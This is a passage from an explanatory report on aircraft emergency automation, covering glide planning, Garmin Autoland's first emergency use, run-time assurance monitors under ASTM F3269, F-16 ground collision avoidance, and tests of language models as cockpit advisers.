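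Choosing a detector by its published score may not help much. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that the best detector changed with the type of image, and that replacing only the underlying network changed the winner in 7 of 13 settings. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) criticizes detectors built on classifiers trained to tell known classes apart. Such a classifier's output can show uncertainty about which class an image belongs to, but not whether the image belongs to any of them, and the classifier can assign a strange image to one class with high confidence. The paper argues that larger models, more data and training on examples of strange inputs do not fix this. The criticism applies only partly to the landing check, because that check compares the network's answer with the known shape of the runway.

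The best reply to the objection is to monitor consequences as well. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, argue that engineers should judge how well the whole robot, not just its learned part, copes with unfamiliar inputs. A crash has too many possible causes to list, but most of them act through a few quantities, such as height, speed and the margin to the edge of the safe set (the states from which some manoeuvre still avoids every failure). If the cargo aeroplane is flying at 50 metres per second, needs 40 to stay controllable and is losing 2 every second, it has five seconds before it becomes uncontrollable. A monitor can work this out from the airspeed alone, whether the cause is a weak engine, ice or something nobody has described. Run 7 of the landing-gear experiment succeeded for the same reason.

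A monitor works only if its measurements are sound. On the 737 MAX, a monitor that relied on the faulty angle-of-attack sensor would have warned of a stall that was not happening. Some errors also have no visible effect until very late. An aircraft whose position estimate is off by 184 metres can descend at a perfect speed and rate to the wrong piece of ground, unless an independent measurement such as GPS reveals the camera's error. Damage can also change the limits. If a bent wing means the cargo aeroplane needs 48 metres per second to stay controllable, it has one second left, while the monitor still shows five.

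## What can the aircraft do when no prepared plan fits?

A monitor can detect that an aircraft is losing speed or height, but the controller still has to respond. If the controller has a prepared plan for the situation, it can switch to that plan immediately. Otherwise, software must work out a new plan while the aircraft keeps moving, and the new plan is useless if it needs height or speed that the aircraft has already lost.

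Designers can prepare more plans before take-off, so that the aircraft rarely needs a new one. They can also set a time limit for the planner, after which the aircraft flies the best plan found so far. To give the planner more time, the aircraft can take a holding action, such as flying level or circling, that keeps it safe for a while.

### Matching the response to the time left

Atkins and Durfee (1997), in *Avoiding Failure via Pre-planned Responses and Time-Bounded Planning*, combined stored plans with time-limited planning. In this version of CIRCA, a controller that detects an unhandled state calculates the shortest time in which the model allows a crash. Its response depends on the result:

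| Shortest time to a crash | Response |
|---|---|
| Short | Switch to a plan in a small, fast memory, within a guaranteed time |
| Long enough to load a plan, perhaps too short to build one | Load a plan from a larger store and run it |
| Very long, or no crash in the model | Build a new plan, with this time as the limit |

Planning in flight fails when a crash is only seconds away, and stored plans alone would have to cover every possible situation. This scheme combines the two, so the planner handles only problems that leave it plenty of time, and the fast memory needs to hold only the most urgent reactions.

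The scheme still cannot handle an unmodelled event that leads quickly to a crash. The planner's time limit must also leave enough time before a possible crash for the aircraft to carry out the plan. The proposal was a short outline, and its designers were still testing it on an aircraft simulator.

### How many seconds does a glide allow?

For an aeroplane without power, the time limit follows from its glide ratio, the distance it flies forward for each metre of height it loses. Paul, Hole and colleagues (2017), in *Flight Trajectory Planning for Fixed-Wing Aircraft in Loss of Thrust Emergencies*, give a ratio of 9 for a Cessna 172, a small single-engine aeroplane, at 65 knots (33 metres per second). For an Airbus A320 they give 17.25. With height h, airspeed v and glide ratio E, in still air,

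sink rate ≈ v/E

time to the ground ≈ hE/v

range = hE

A Cessna at 900 metres therefore sinks at 3.7 metres per second. It has about four minutes and can glide 8.1 kilometres.

Turns reduce the range. At a bank angle φ, the glide ratio falls to E cos φ, and the radius of the turn is

r = v²/(a tan φ)

where a is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². With 30 degrees of bank, the Cessna's glide ratio is 7.8 and the radius is just under 200 metres. Half a turn takes 19 seconds and costs 80 metres of height. A bank of 45 degrees would cost only 56 metres, because the turn is tighter, but it leaves less margin above the stall.

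Suppose that three runways lie along the line of flight, all at the same elevation:

| Runway | Height needed | Height to spare |
|---|---|---|
| A, 7 km ahead | 778 m | 122 m |
| B, 6 km behind | 747 m, including the turn | 153 m |
| C, 8.5 km ahead | 944 m | None: out of reach |

B looks best, but the comparison changes while the planner runs. If the aeroplane flies straight on, A stays within reach, but B is out of reach after about 20 seconds. Each second, the aeroplane loses 3.7 metres of height and moves 33 metres farther from B, and it would lose another 3.7 metres flying that distance back. If the planner took 30 seconds to choose B, the aeroplane would arrive there 70 metres too low.

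The choice of holding action therefore affects which plans remain possible. Circling keeps B within reach for longer but uses up about 4.3 metres of height a second, which the Cessna needs to reach A. Against a headwind of 10 metres per second, the Cessna could glide only 5.7 kilometres ahead, and B would be the only runway within reach.

From 100 metres, the same aeroplane has 27 seconds and a range of 900 metres, and a 180-degree turn would use most of its height. Its controller needs a stored reaction, usually to land roughly straight ahead.

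### The Hudson River landing

Paul and colleagues applied this geometry to US Airways flight 1549, an A320 that lost power in both engines after hitting a flock of geese near New York in January 2009. The crew landed on the Hudson River, and everyone aboard survived. The researchers took the aircraft's position, height and heading from the flight recorder at four-second intervals, starting when a pilot said "birds". At each point, their software searched for a glide path back to LaGuardia, the airport the flight had just left.

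With a glide ratio of 17.25, the software at first found paths to two runways. From 20 seconds after the bird strike, every path needed turns with 45 degrees of bank. At 28 seconds only one runway was within reach, and at 32 seconds there was none. With a ratio of 19, which the researchers obtained from a flight simulator and which is 10 per cent higher, the last path was at 36 seconds, eight seconds later than with 17.25.

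The software can also estimate the ratio during the flight by comparing the distance covered with the height lost. The estimate reflects wind, wing damage and any remaining engine power, so the software does not need to diagnose the cause. The method therefore suits some unanticipated events, such as the case where the cargo aeroplane's engine is neither working nor failed.

However, the software needs data to make the estimate, and it waits for 10 seconds of steady descent to filter out brief disturbances. Flight 1549 kept climbing for 16 seconds after the bird strike, so the first estimate could not have come until about 26 seconds after the strike, when the last runway was nearly out of reach. A controller would have had to start turning using a stored value and correct its path later.

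These results show that glide paths existed, but not that the crew should have flown one. Paul and colleagues ranked the paths by an average of six measures, such as length and steep turns near the ground, but none was based on the number of people below. If the aircraft had fallen short of LaGuardia, it could have crashed in a densely populated city.

### Three seconds to plan a landing

In *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (2026), Tekaslan and CIRCA-II's designer, Atkins, built a planner for a Cessna 182 that loses its engine near Washington, D.C. The planner first scores the available runways, giving most weight to the aircraft's height relative to its distance from each runway. It then searches for a path to the best one step by step, preferring steps that avoid busy air routes and populated areas.

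The planner also calculates a much simpler Dubins path, which joins a turn, a straight line and another turn. The aircraft flies this path if the search fails or finds nothing better. The researchers limited planning to three seconds because a Cessna needs about that long anyway to settle into a steady glide after its engine fails.

The planner was tested on 1,000 simulated engine failures. When it considered only air traffic, the search failed in 18 cases and the simple method in 7, but at least one of them worked in every case. The risk of the two paths differed by more than 2 per cent in 716 cases, and the search found the safer path in 621 of those. These totals include cases in which the search failed for the first runway and had to start again for another.

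The time limit makes the results less impressive. In cases where the search reached its first-choice runway and the two paths differed clearly in risk, it finished with a safer path within three seconds on a laptop 62 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 36 per cent when the search also had to consider the population below. A version of the search that found the best possible path took minutes. The design therefore regularly relies on the simple path.

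Tekaslan and Atkins assumed that at least one runway was within reach and that the wind was steady and known. They mapped airport traffic from flights recorded over a single afternoon and evening, so the planner avoids places where aircraft usually fly, rather than the aircraft there at the time.

### Finding the fault first

An engine failure is fairly easy to recognise, but other faults can have several possible causes that call for different plans. NASA's Decision Maker, software for uncrewed aircraft, can order a manoeuvre to find out which cause is the right one. Schumann, Mahadevan and colleagues, in *Model-Based On-Board Decision Making for Autonomous Aircraft*, describe how it builds a plan from actions that it tries in order, starting with those that disturb the mission least:

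1. Follow the existing flight plan.
2. Fly a test manoeuvre to identify the fault.
3. Switch to a backup, such as a second battery.
4. Skip a point on the route.
5. Divert to an emergency landing site.
6. Land at the nearest safe point.
7. Release the parachute.

For each action, the software predicts the aircraft's resulting position and battery charge, then checks them against the limits that the fault imposes. A weak battery, for example, rules out steep climbs. If the action passes, the software plans the next step from the predicted state; otherwise it goes back and tries another action. It can therefore produce a sequence of actions that nobody stored in advance.

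NASA flew the Decision Maker on an eight-rotor drone surveying a field from a height of about 4 metres. After two minutes, the ground station made the drone's laser altimeter appear to fail. The altimeters disagreed, and the fault could have been in the laser, the barometer or the GPS. The Decision Maker ordered a climb of 4 metres. The laser reading stayed constant while the other two rose, which showed that the laser was faulty.

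The survey needed a working laser, and the drone had no spare. The software therefore considered three landing sites. It rejected one because reaching it meant crossing a fence without precise height readings, and another because the route crossed airspace reserved for other drones. It found a longer route to the third site and flew there. A safety pilot handled the take-off and the final landing.

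The flight shows that this kind of planning can work on a small aircraft, but engineers had put the fault, the test climb and the landing sites into the model. The software can combine known faults and actions in new ways, but it has no equivalent method for a fault missing from the model. Its search would also need a time limit and a fallback, like those in the Cessna planner. Schumann and colleagues left verifying the software to future work.

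### Flying a damaged aircraft

A new path helps only if the controller can still follow it. If damage halves the effect of the elevator, the control surface that raises and lowers the nose, a controller tuned for the intact aircraft will produce only half the intended response. An adaptive controller measures the difference between the expected and actual motion and adjusts its gains to compensate. In this case, it would double its elevator commands, if the elevator can move that far.

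The X-15's MH-96, whose oscillation broke up the aircraft in 1967, was an early adaptive controller. Adaptive controllers are useful because they change their own gains in flight, but this also makes them hard to approve. Engineers can test a controller with fixed gains at a range of speeds and heights and measure how close it comes to instability. An adaptive controller's gains depend on the whole flight so far, so in an emergency it may be using gains that nobody has tested. A faulty sensor can also cause it to adjust for damage that has not happened. Limiting the gains makes testing easier but reduces how much damage the controller can handle.

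Even a perfect adaptive controller cannot restore a lost control surface, so the planner must account for what the aircraft can still do. CPS-VO's *Virtual Sully* outlines a Georgia Tech project on this problem that ran from 2019 to 2024. In a conventional design, the planner sends a path to the controller and receives no information about whether the damaged aircraft can fly it. The project aimed to estimate the remaining control and use that estimate to change the path or even the destination. The outline describes plans for simulations and drone flights but no results.

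### Language models as advisers

Some researchers hope that language models can advise pilots in emergencies. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) connects a language model to a flight simulator. It gives the model live flight data, the weather and relevant passages from the aircraft's manuals, and the model recommends what to do.

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models carry out emergency procedures. It tested 12 models in a simulated cockpit on 73 tasks, such as restarting a Cessna's engine in flight. The models read the instruments and set the switches, while another pilot was assumed to be flying the aircraft. The models did not have the aircraft's handbook, so they had to rely on what they already knew.

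The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, completed the whole procedure without breaking a safety rule in 72.6 per cent of attempts. It succeeded in all three attempts on only 53.4 per cent of tasks. Across all models, two-thirds of failed attempts achieved the critical results but missed other required steps. Models also left out steps they had carried out in other attempts at the same task. Some errors came from advice that is sensible in general but wrong for the particular aircraft, so access to the handbook would probably help.

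These tests provide little evidence about emergencies without a prepared plan, because every task had a correct procedure from the handbook. They also omit time pressure. The simulated cockpit changes only when the model operates a control, so the situation doesn't get worse while the model thinks. For now, the evidence supports using language models to help a crew find and check a procedure, with the crew still deciding what to do.

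### Garmin Autoland

Autoland, a system from the aircraft electronics maker Garmin, plans and flies an emergency landing by itself when the pilot can no longer fly. It is already in wide use. The Air Current reports that it was inspired by a 1999 accident in which a Learjet lost cabin pressure and flew on for hours with an unresponsive crew before it crashed. Autoland was first certified in May 2020, on the Piper M600 SLS, according to AVweb.

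Anyone aboard can start Autoland by pressing a button. It can also start by itself if the pilot stops using the controls, the aircraft gets into an unsafe attitude or the cabin loses pressure. According to AOPA's *hands off*, when a pilot has been inactive for too long, the displays first show "Are you alert?" If nobody responds, an emergency descent mode takes the aircraft down to an altitude where people can breathe. This mode starts immediately if the cabin loses pressure.

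Autoland then uses a holding action. It keeps the wings level and the speed steady, or climbs if there is high ground nearby, while it works out where to go. Franklin (2021), in *Emergency Autoland*, an article for the European regulator, describes the rest of the process:

- Autoland considers airports within 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres) that have a published satellite-guided approach. It compares runway size, distance, fuel, terrain and weather, and it avoids the busiest airports. It picks another destination if the rain or snow there becomes too heavy.
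- It sets the aircraft's transponder to the emergency code and sends a mayday call on the last frequency the pilot used. Twenty-five seconds after starting, it announces "pilot incapacitation", the destination, the runway and the time to landing. It repeats this on the emergency frequency and later on the airport's own frequency, after listening for a gap in the radio traffic.
- It flies the approach, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. It then warns other traffic that the aircraft is blocking the runway.

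If Autoland finds no airport, for example over an ocean, it keeps searching and broadcasts that it is doing so. It cannot follow instructions from air traffic control. A pilot who recovers can switch it off.

Airliners have landed automatically in fog for decades, but their systems need two or three of each critical component and suitably equipped airports. The Air Current reports that Garmin persuaded regulators to relax some of the reliability standards for Autoland, because a flight without a working pilot is already likely to end in a crash. To use invented numbers, if pilots became unable to fly once in a million flight hours and Autoland then failed once in 1,000 attempts, the combination would cause one crash in a billion flight hours. Garmin has not disclosed which requirements the regulators relaxed.

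### The first emergency use

On 20 December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. It suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet (7,000 metres). The pilots put on their oxygen masks at once, according to the operator's statement in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation*. The emergency descent mode and Autoland started automatically, and Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

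Both pilots remained conscious and could have switched Autoland off. They left it on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why cabin pressure had failed. The operator also cited the system's all-or-nothing design, which does not let a crew take back only some tasks. The operator said the pilots were ready to take over if anything went wrong.

Meanwhile, Autoland repeatedly announced "pilot incapacitation", which was untrue. A loss of pressure had triggered Autoland, but the wording of its message is fixed. Another pilot in the area heard one of the crew report the pressure loss on the emergency frequency, apparently through an oxygen mask. The crew could not change to the tower's frequency without cancelling Autoland, according to radio traffic quoted by The Air Current. The tower controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a radio, cleared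 it to land on any runway and kept other traffic away.

One broadcast put the aircraft two miles from the airport and 19 minutes from landing. The King Air flew a wide circle to the southeast, lined up with the runway and landed safely at about 2:20 p.m. It flew home the next day. *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (Sweeney and Ali, 2025) reported that the FAA had opened an investigation and that the NTSB was gathering information to decide whether to open one too. The article had at first repeated the false message that the pilot was incapacitated.

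The false broadcast did little harm this time, because controllers would have cleared the runway for either emergency. But it shows a weakness in Autoland's trigger, which assumes that the pilots cannot fly after a loss of pressure and starts the system without prompting them to confirm they are alert. Starting immediately is reasonable when the pilots may have only seconds of useful consciousness, but the system could prompt them later and correct its message if they respond.

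The crew's decision also conflicts with the assumptions behind Autoland's approval. The King Air's flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, although a captain may break any rule to the extent an emergency requires. If healthy crews use Autoland, aircraft will depend on it more often than assumed in the safety argument. Those crews can take over, but they need to know its limits. For example, the manual does not mention that Autoland cannot abandon a landing and go around for another attempt.

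### What Autoland cannot do

By October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, according to Garmin (2026), up from about 1,700 at the time of the Denver landing. It was available on more than 15 models and reached twin-engine jets for the first time that year. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counted only one recorded use in a real emergency, which is too few to establish a failure rate.

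Autoland can take over from a pilot who cannot fly, but only if the aircraft is still flyable. Garmin warns that Autoland does not work if the aircraft has mechanical problems, runs out of fuel or has controls that cannot move freely. It also needs Garmin's displays, sensors and autopilot to be working. The King Air had a mechanical fault, but not in anything Autoland needed for the landing.

It also cannot replace the glide planners, because it is not designed to land an aircraft after an engine failure. Flying level while a computer searches for an airport works only if the aircraft can maintain its height, and the cargo aeroplane may not be able to do that with a failed engine.

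## Can a simple trusted system guard a complex one?

Garmin's Autoland takes over from a pilot who can no longer fly. Engineers use a similar arrangement, called run-time assurance, for software they cannot fully trust. An untrusted primary controller flies the aircraft most of the time, while a trusted monitor checks where the aircraft is heading. If the monitor finds that the aircraft is about to become unsafe, a switch hands control to a trusted backup controller, which performs a simple manoeuvre, such as rolling level and pulling up.

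The trusted parts can be far simpler than the primary controller because they don't need to plan a route round a storm or find a runway in a camera image. The monitor only has to work out whether the backup manoeuvre would still succeed. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), engineers also don't have to verify the guard again each time they change the primary controller, because the guard's safety does not depend on how that controller works. The paper adds that engineers should still have some confidence in the primary controller.

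### From Simplex to an aviation standard

Run-time assurance grew out of the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software safely while it was running. In 2001 Lui Sha applied it to aerospace and described the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity". According to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues in *ASTM F3269*, US Air Force researchers were using the name "run time assurance" by 2013, and by 2015 others had developed designs with several backups and with a guard at each layer of control, from stabilising the aircraft to planning its mission.

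ASTM published F3269, its standard for such systems, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The revision, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), calls the untrusted part a complex function. The term covers any software or hardware that has not been through accepted aviation development processes, including neural networks and proven car components whose source code is unavailable. ASTM wrote the standard for unmanned aircraft but allows its use on others, and a human may serve as either the complex function or the backup.

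| Component | What it does | Trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Controls the aircraft in normal operation | No |
| Input manager | Checks sensor data for consistency and passes on only validated data | Yes |
| Safety monitor | Compares the behaviour of the aircraft, the complex function or both with a trigger threshold, and selects which controller to use | Yes |
| Recovery function | Produces commands that keep the aircraft safe; there may be several | Yes |
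| Switch | Sends the selected controller's commands to the aircraft | Yes |

The trusted parts must be as dependable as the complex function would need to be without them. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if a failure of that function could destroy the aircraft, its guard needs design assurance level A, the strictest. Using a guard therefore applies the same development standard to a smaller program.

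The 2017 edition divides the recovery time into stages: the time for the sensors and input manager to supply data, for the monitor and switch to respond, for the backup to start its manoeuvre, and for the manoeuvre to work. The designer adds these up for each backup and sets the trigger threshold early enough to allow for the total, with a safety buffer if the risk assessment shows that one is needed. The 2021 edition distinguishes this threshold from the predefined bounds, the limits the aircraft must never cross. If the aircraft crosses one, the whole run-time assurance system has failed.

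Coverage is the range of conditions in which the guard works. Wherever the complex function is meant to operate, the designer needs a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the designer must develop it or forbid the aircraft to operate there. For example, pulling up does not help an aeroplane that is already close to stalling, so at low speed it would need another backup, such as lowering the nose, and a monitor that triggers it.

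### When must the monitor act?

An aircraft can be well above the ground but already unable to avoid hitting it. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed but can no longer stop in time. The monitor must therefore act while the backup manoeuvre can still prevent the crash. For a simple dive, the latest moment to act can be calculated with basic physics.

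Suppose an aircraft sinks at speed v and the backup gives it a constant upward acceleration a, after subtracting gravity. The aircraft stops sinking after v/a seconds. Its average sink rate over that time is v/2, so it loses v²/(2a) of height. It also loses vτ during the delay τ before the pull-up begins. The monitor must switch to the backup before the height above the ground, h, falls below

h = vτ + v²/(2a) + b

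where b is a buffer for errors.

A fighter that pulls 5 g produces lift equal to five times its weight. One fifth of that lift cancels gravity, and the rest accelerates the aircraft upward at about 39 m/s². If the fighter is sinking at 100 metres per second, it takes 2.6 seconds to stop sinking and loses 128 metres of altitude. If sensing and switching take half a second, it loses another 50 metres, for a total of 178. That half-second must include both the wait for the monitor's next run and the run itself.

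Because v is squared, doubling the sink rate to 200 metres per second would quadruple the height lost in the pull-up, to 513 metres. The formula also slightly underestimates the loss, because in a dive the lift points partly forward. For an aircraft flying at a steady 206 metres per second (400 knots), the loss at the original sink rate would be about 134 metres instead of 128.

The required height is only as accurate as the numbers in the formula. The table shows how much more height the aircraft would need if one of them were wrong or if one more thing happened:

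| Change | Height needed | Extra |
|---|---|---|
| None | 178 m | 0 |
| Switching to the backup takes 0.7 seconds, not 0.5 | 198 m | 20 m |
| The aircraft is 10 per cent heavier than the monitor assumes, with the same lift | 194 m | 16 m |
| The true sink rate is 10 per cent higher than measured | 210 m | 32 m |
| The ground is 30 metres higher than on the map | 208 m | 30 m |
| The primary controller removes all lift during the half-second delay | 192 m | 14 m |
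| The aircraft must first spend one second rolling level | 278 m | 100 m |

Adding 10 per cent to the aircraft's weight reduces its net acceleration by 11 per cent, to about 35 m/s². With the same lift, the heavier aircraft pulls only 4.5 g, and gravity still cancels 1 g of that.

A 50-metre buffer would cover any single error in the table except the roll, which the monitor can calculate from the bank angle. It would not cover several errors at once. If the aircraft is heavier than assumed, sinks faster than measured and is over higher ground than the map shows, it needs 81 metres more than planned.

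The monitor can also get the wrong ground height from an accurate map. If the navigation system puts the aircraft 100 metres from its true position over ground that rises one metre in every five, the monitor uses a ground height that is wrong by up to 20 metres.

Few real manoeuvres fit such a simple formula. A monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre during the flight. In the version that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the monitor does the following at each step:

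1. It predicts where the primary controller's command would take the aircraft by the next step.
2. From that predicted state, it simulates the backup manoeuvre.
3. If the simulated aircraft stays clear of every limit and ends in a state known to be safe, the monitor allows the command. Otherwise, it switches to the backup.

This guarantees a working backup whatever the primary controller does, as long as the simulation matches reality. The backup works at the start of the flight, and the monitor allows only commands after which the backup would still work.

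The simulated manoeuvre must also end in a safe state. A ground vehicle or a helicopter-like aircraft can stop, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, for example in a holding circle. A guard for a pilotless aeroplane therefore also needs a backup that can land.

After the manoeuvre, the switch can return control to the primary controller, but if it does so too early, the same fault may cause another dive, and the aircraft could alternate between diving and pulling up. Engineers can avoid this by keeping the backup in control until the danger has clearly passed, or for the rest of the flight. The 2017 edition of F3269 suggests treating repeated recoveries on one flight as a sign that the complex function is not working properly.

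### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The best evidence that a simple guard works comes from fighter aircraft. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on the US Air Force's F-16s in late 2014. The pilot is the primary controller, and the backup manoeuvre is to roll the wings level and then pull up at 5 g.

Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began immediately. It scans the terrain database around that path, reduces the terrain to a simplified profile and adds buffers for uncertainty. When the predicted path touches the profile, the system takes control. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

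According to Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, the system's requirements have a strict order:

1. Do no harm. The system must not put the aircraft out of control, exceed the limits of aircraft or pilot, or create a new danger.
2. Do not interfere. It must let pilots fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation.
3. Prevent collisions.

Auto GCAS puts preventing collisions last among its priorities because an unnecessary 5 g pull can itself cause an accident, for instance while the fighter is connected to a tanker aircraft. It therefore doesn't act during refuelling or landing, or when the aircraft is too slow or its angle of attack is too high. It also switches itself off if a system it depends on fails. The accidents on the 737 MAX and Qantas flight 72 support this order of priorities, because in each case an automatic function intended to keep the aircraft within limits pushed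 the nose down when nothing was wrong.

The second requirement limits how large the buffers can be. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground at various angles and speeds and started the recovery when they felt they had to. The developers concluded that an automatic recovery would not bother pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. At a sink rate of 100 metres per second, that is 150 metres of height. Errors in the map, the navigation and the aircraft model must together fit within that height. Pilots can choose a setting with smaller buffers for low flying, but it gives less protection. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

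In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, an average of more than 270 metres per second. By the formula above, a 5 g pull-up from that sink rate takes at least 900 metres. The instructor radioed "two recover" three times. Auto GCAS started the recovery at about the third call, and the aircraft levelled off less than 3,000 feet (900 metres) above the ground.

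Auto GCAS has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page gives the same numbers but appears to date from before mid-2019, so the count may be out of date. The company attributes 26 per cent of F-16 losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these fatal crashes. If both figures are right, it could prevent almost three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths.

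The Air Force could have had these benefits sooner. Auto GCAS was fully functional in the early 1990s, but a study of accident data halted the programme. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the study had left out flying hours, so nobody could calculate accident rates from it. When he added them, the data showed that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who reacted too late or were incapacitated, not from combat or mechanical failure. The system has since spread to the F-35, and the US Navy is to begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

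A 98 per cent success rate is excellent for a fighter but would be too low for an airliner with an untrusted controller. Suppose such a controller would fly into the ground once in 100,000 hours. A guard that prevents 98 per cent of these crashes still allows one every five million hours, which is 200 times the limit of one per billion hours. To meet the limit, the guard could fail no more than once in 10,000 interventions. In tests that ended in 2010, Auto GCAS completed 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. At 95 per cent confidence, that result rules out only failure rates above about one in 560.

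The F-16 record is also weak evidence of how well a guard would contain faulty software. An unconscious pilot mostly stops giving commands, and the aircraft follows a fairly predictable path. A faulty controller might keep moving the control surfaces and put the aircraft into a spin, which rolling level and pulling up would not stop. A guard for such a controller would also need a monitor that acts before the aircraft stalls.

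### Several monitors on one aircraft

A pilotless aircraft has to avoid the ground, other aircraft, forbidden airspace and bad places to land. NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center developed the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) to combine separate monitors for these dangers. EVAA grew out of the work on Auto GCAS. Hook and Skoog argue in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* that several simple monitors are more robust and easier to verify than one large one.

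When a monitor in EVAA predicts a violation, it requests a manoeuvre and reports how serious the violation's consequences would be. A component called the Moral Compass selects the manoeuvre requested for the violation with the most serious consequences. It follows written rules of behaviour that determine when safety takes priority over the mission and when human life takes priority over the aircraft. Another component translates the manoeuvre into commands for an ordinary autopilot. NASA planned the system for an unmanned aircraft with a wingspan of 4.5 metres and a maximum weight of 52 kilograms.

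EVAA deals with the most serious danger first, then the next, as a human pilot would. Hobbs and colleagues point out that handling dangers in this order can break a limit unnecessarily. If an aircraft is about to hit a hill and also to leave its permitted airspace, the ground monitor takes priority and the aircraft climbs straight ahead, across the boundary, even though a climbing turn might have avoided both dangers.

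An integrated system can find the climbing turn because it considers all the limits together. The US Air Force's Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System does this for the ground and other aircraft. When two fighters are on a collision course at low altitude, the system first discards every escape manoeuvre that would hit the ground. But integrated systems take longer and cost more to develop, and protecting against a new danger means revising the design.

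Separate monitors are easier to add, but they make the component that chooses between them harder to verify. With five monitors, there are 26 combinations of two or more that could trigger at the same time. The component cannot always choose by severity alone. Hitting a hill and hitting another aircraft are both catastrophic, so the choice should depend on which will happen first and how long each escape takes. The 2017 edition of F3269 recommends considering recovery times as well as outcomes. Nagarajan and colleagues, writing while the revision was still a draft, said this problem needed more detailed study.

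### Dangers without a monitor

A guard protects only against dangers for which somebody wrote a monitor. A ground collision monitor would not have helped on Qantas flight 72, because the aircraft dived at cruising height, far above the ground. The designers would have needed a monitor for sudden pitching in cruise to protect the people aboard, and a way to tell a false nose-down command from one needed to avoid a stall.

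Supporters can reply that a guard that monitors consequences doesn't need to diagnose their cause. Auto GCAS does not detect whether a pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted, so it would respond the same way to a cause nobody had thought of, provided the aircraft could still pull up. This is a good reply for collisions with the ground, because they always involve a loss of clearance.

A simple trusted system is a weaker guard against outcomes that nobody listed or that the aircraft cannot measure. The coverage rule in F3269 limits the aircraft to conditions in which it has both a monitor and a backup, but designers choose the quantities that describe those conditions. If they choose speed and height but leave out ice, the coverage can look complete even though the backup fails on an icy wing.

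### Backups on a damaged aircraft

Damage can make the backup manoeuvre fail just when the aircraft needs it. If the fighter in the earlier example could pull only 3 g, its net acceleration would fall from 39 to about 20 m/s², and it would need about 305 metres instead of 178. A monitor designed for an intact aircraft would switch to the backup more than 100 metres too late, or about 75 metres too late with a 50-metre buffer.

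A monitor that simulates the manoeuvre during flight can cope with this if something supplies it with new performance figures. Engineers then only have to change the numbers in the simulation, whereas they would have to recalculate a boundary computed before the flight. But the controller first has to measure the damage, as the glide planners in the last section measure a new glide ratio. Until then, the monitor can assume a range of possible performance and act on the worst case, which uses more height and causes more false recoveries.

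Designers can also provide more than one backup. Experimental versions of Auto GCAS for small drones and cargo aircraft choose from three or more manoeuvres, and usually wait to intervene until only one would still work. The cargo aeroplane that lost an engine at a hundred metres could not rely on a strong pull-up, which would slow it further and bring it closer to losing control. It would need a gentler backup that lowers the nose and lands ahead.

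If nobody is aboard, the last backup can be to end the flight. The German Aerospace Center studied a cargo drone with a monitor that terminates the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, to keep it from flying on over a town. A damaged aircraft can do this much more easily than it can land, but the backup works only if the drone is over empty land when the monitor acts.

### Sensors that fail for everyone

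A faulty sensor can mislead the primary controller and also disable the guard. This happened to an F-16 in South Korea on 6 May 2023. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes a partial loss of electrical power in cloud 11 seconds after take-off. The main attitude display kept moving but gave false readings without any warning, and it disagreed with the standby instrument. The pilot became disoriented, descended unintentionally and ejected 710 feet (216 metres) above the ground, and the aircraft was destroyed.

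Auto GCAS could not help because the same power loss had disabled it. Switching off was consistent with the requirement to do no harm, since a guard with a false horizon could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. But it left the pilot without protection when the pilot most needed it. The aircraft immediately reported that Auto GCAS had failed, but it did not report a fault in the attitude equipment.

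The same point came up in Taiwan's debate over its F-16s after one without Auto GCAS crashed into the sea in January 2026. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that a former instructor warned against blaming the crash on the system's absence. Auto GCAS takes its data from the mission computer, so it would not have worked if that computer had failed.

The input manager in F3269 is meant to catch bad data by comparing independent measurements using known rules of motion. If the attitude sensor shows the wings level but the satellite position traces a tight curve, one of them is probably wrong. EVAA adds a second switch for when data become unreliable, so that its monitors can keep working with less certainty in an emergency instead of shutting down. Keeping them running matters more on a pilotless aircraft, where nobody can take over if they shut down.

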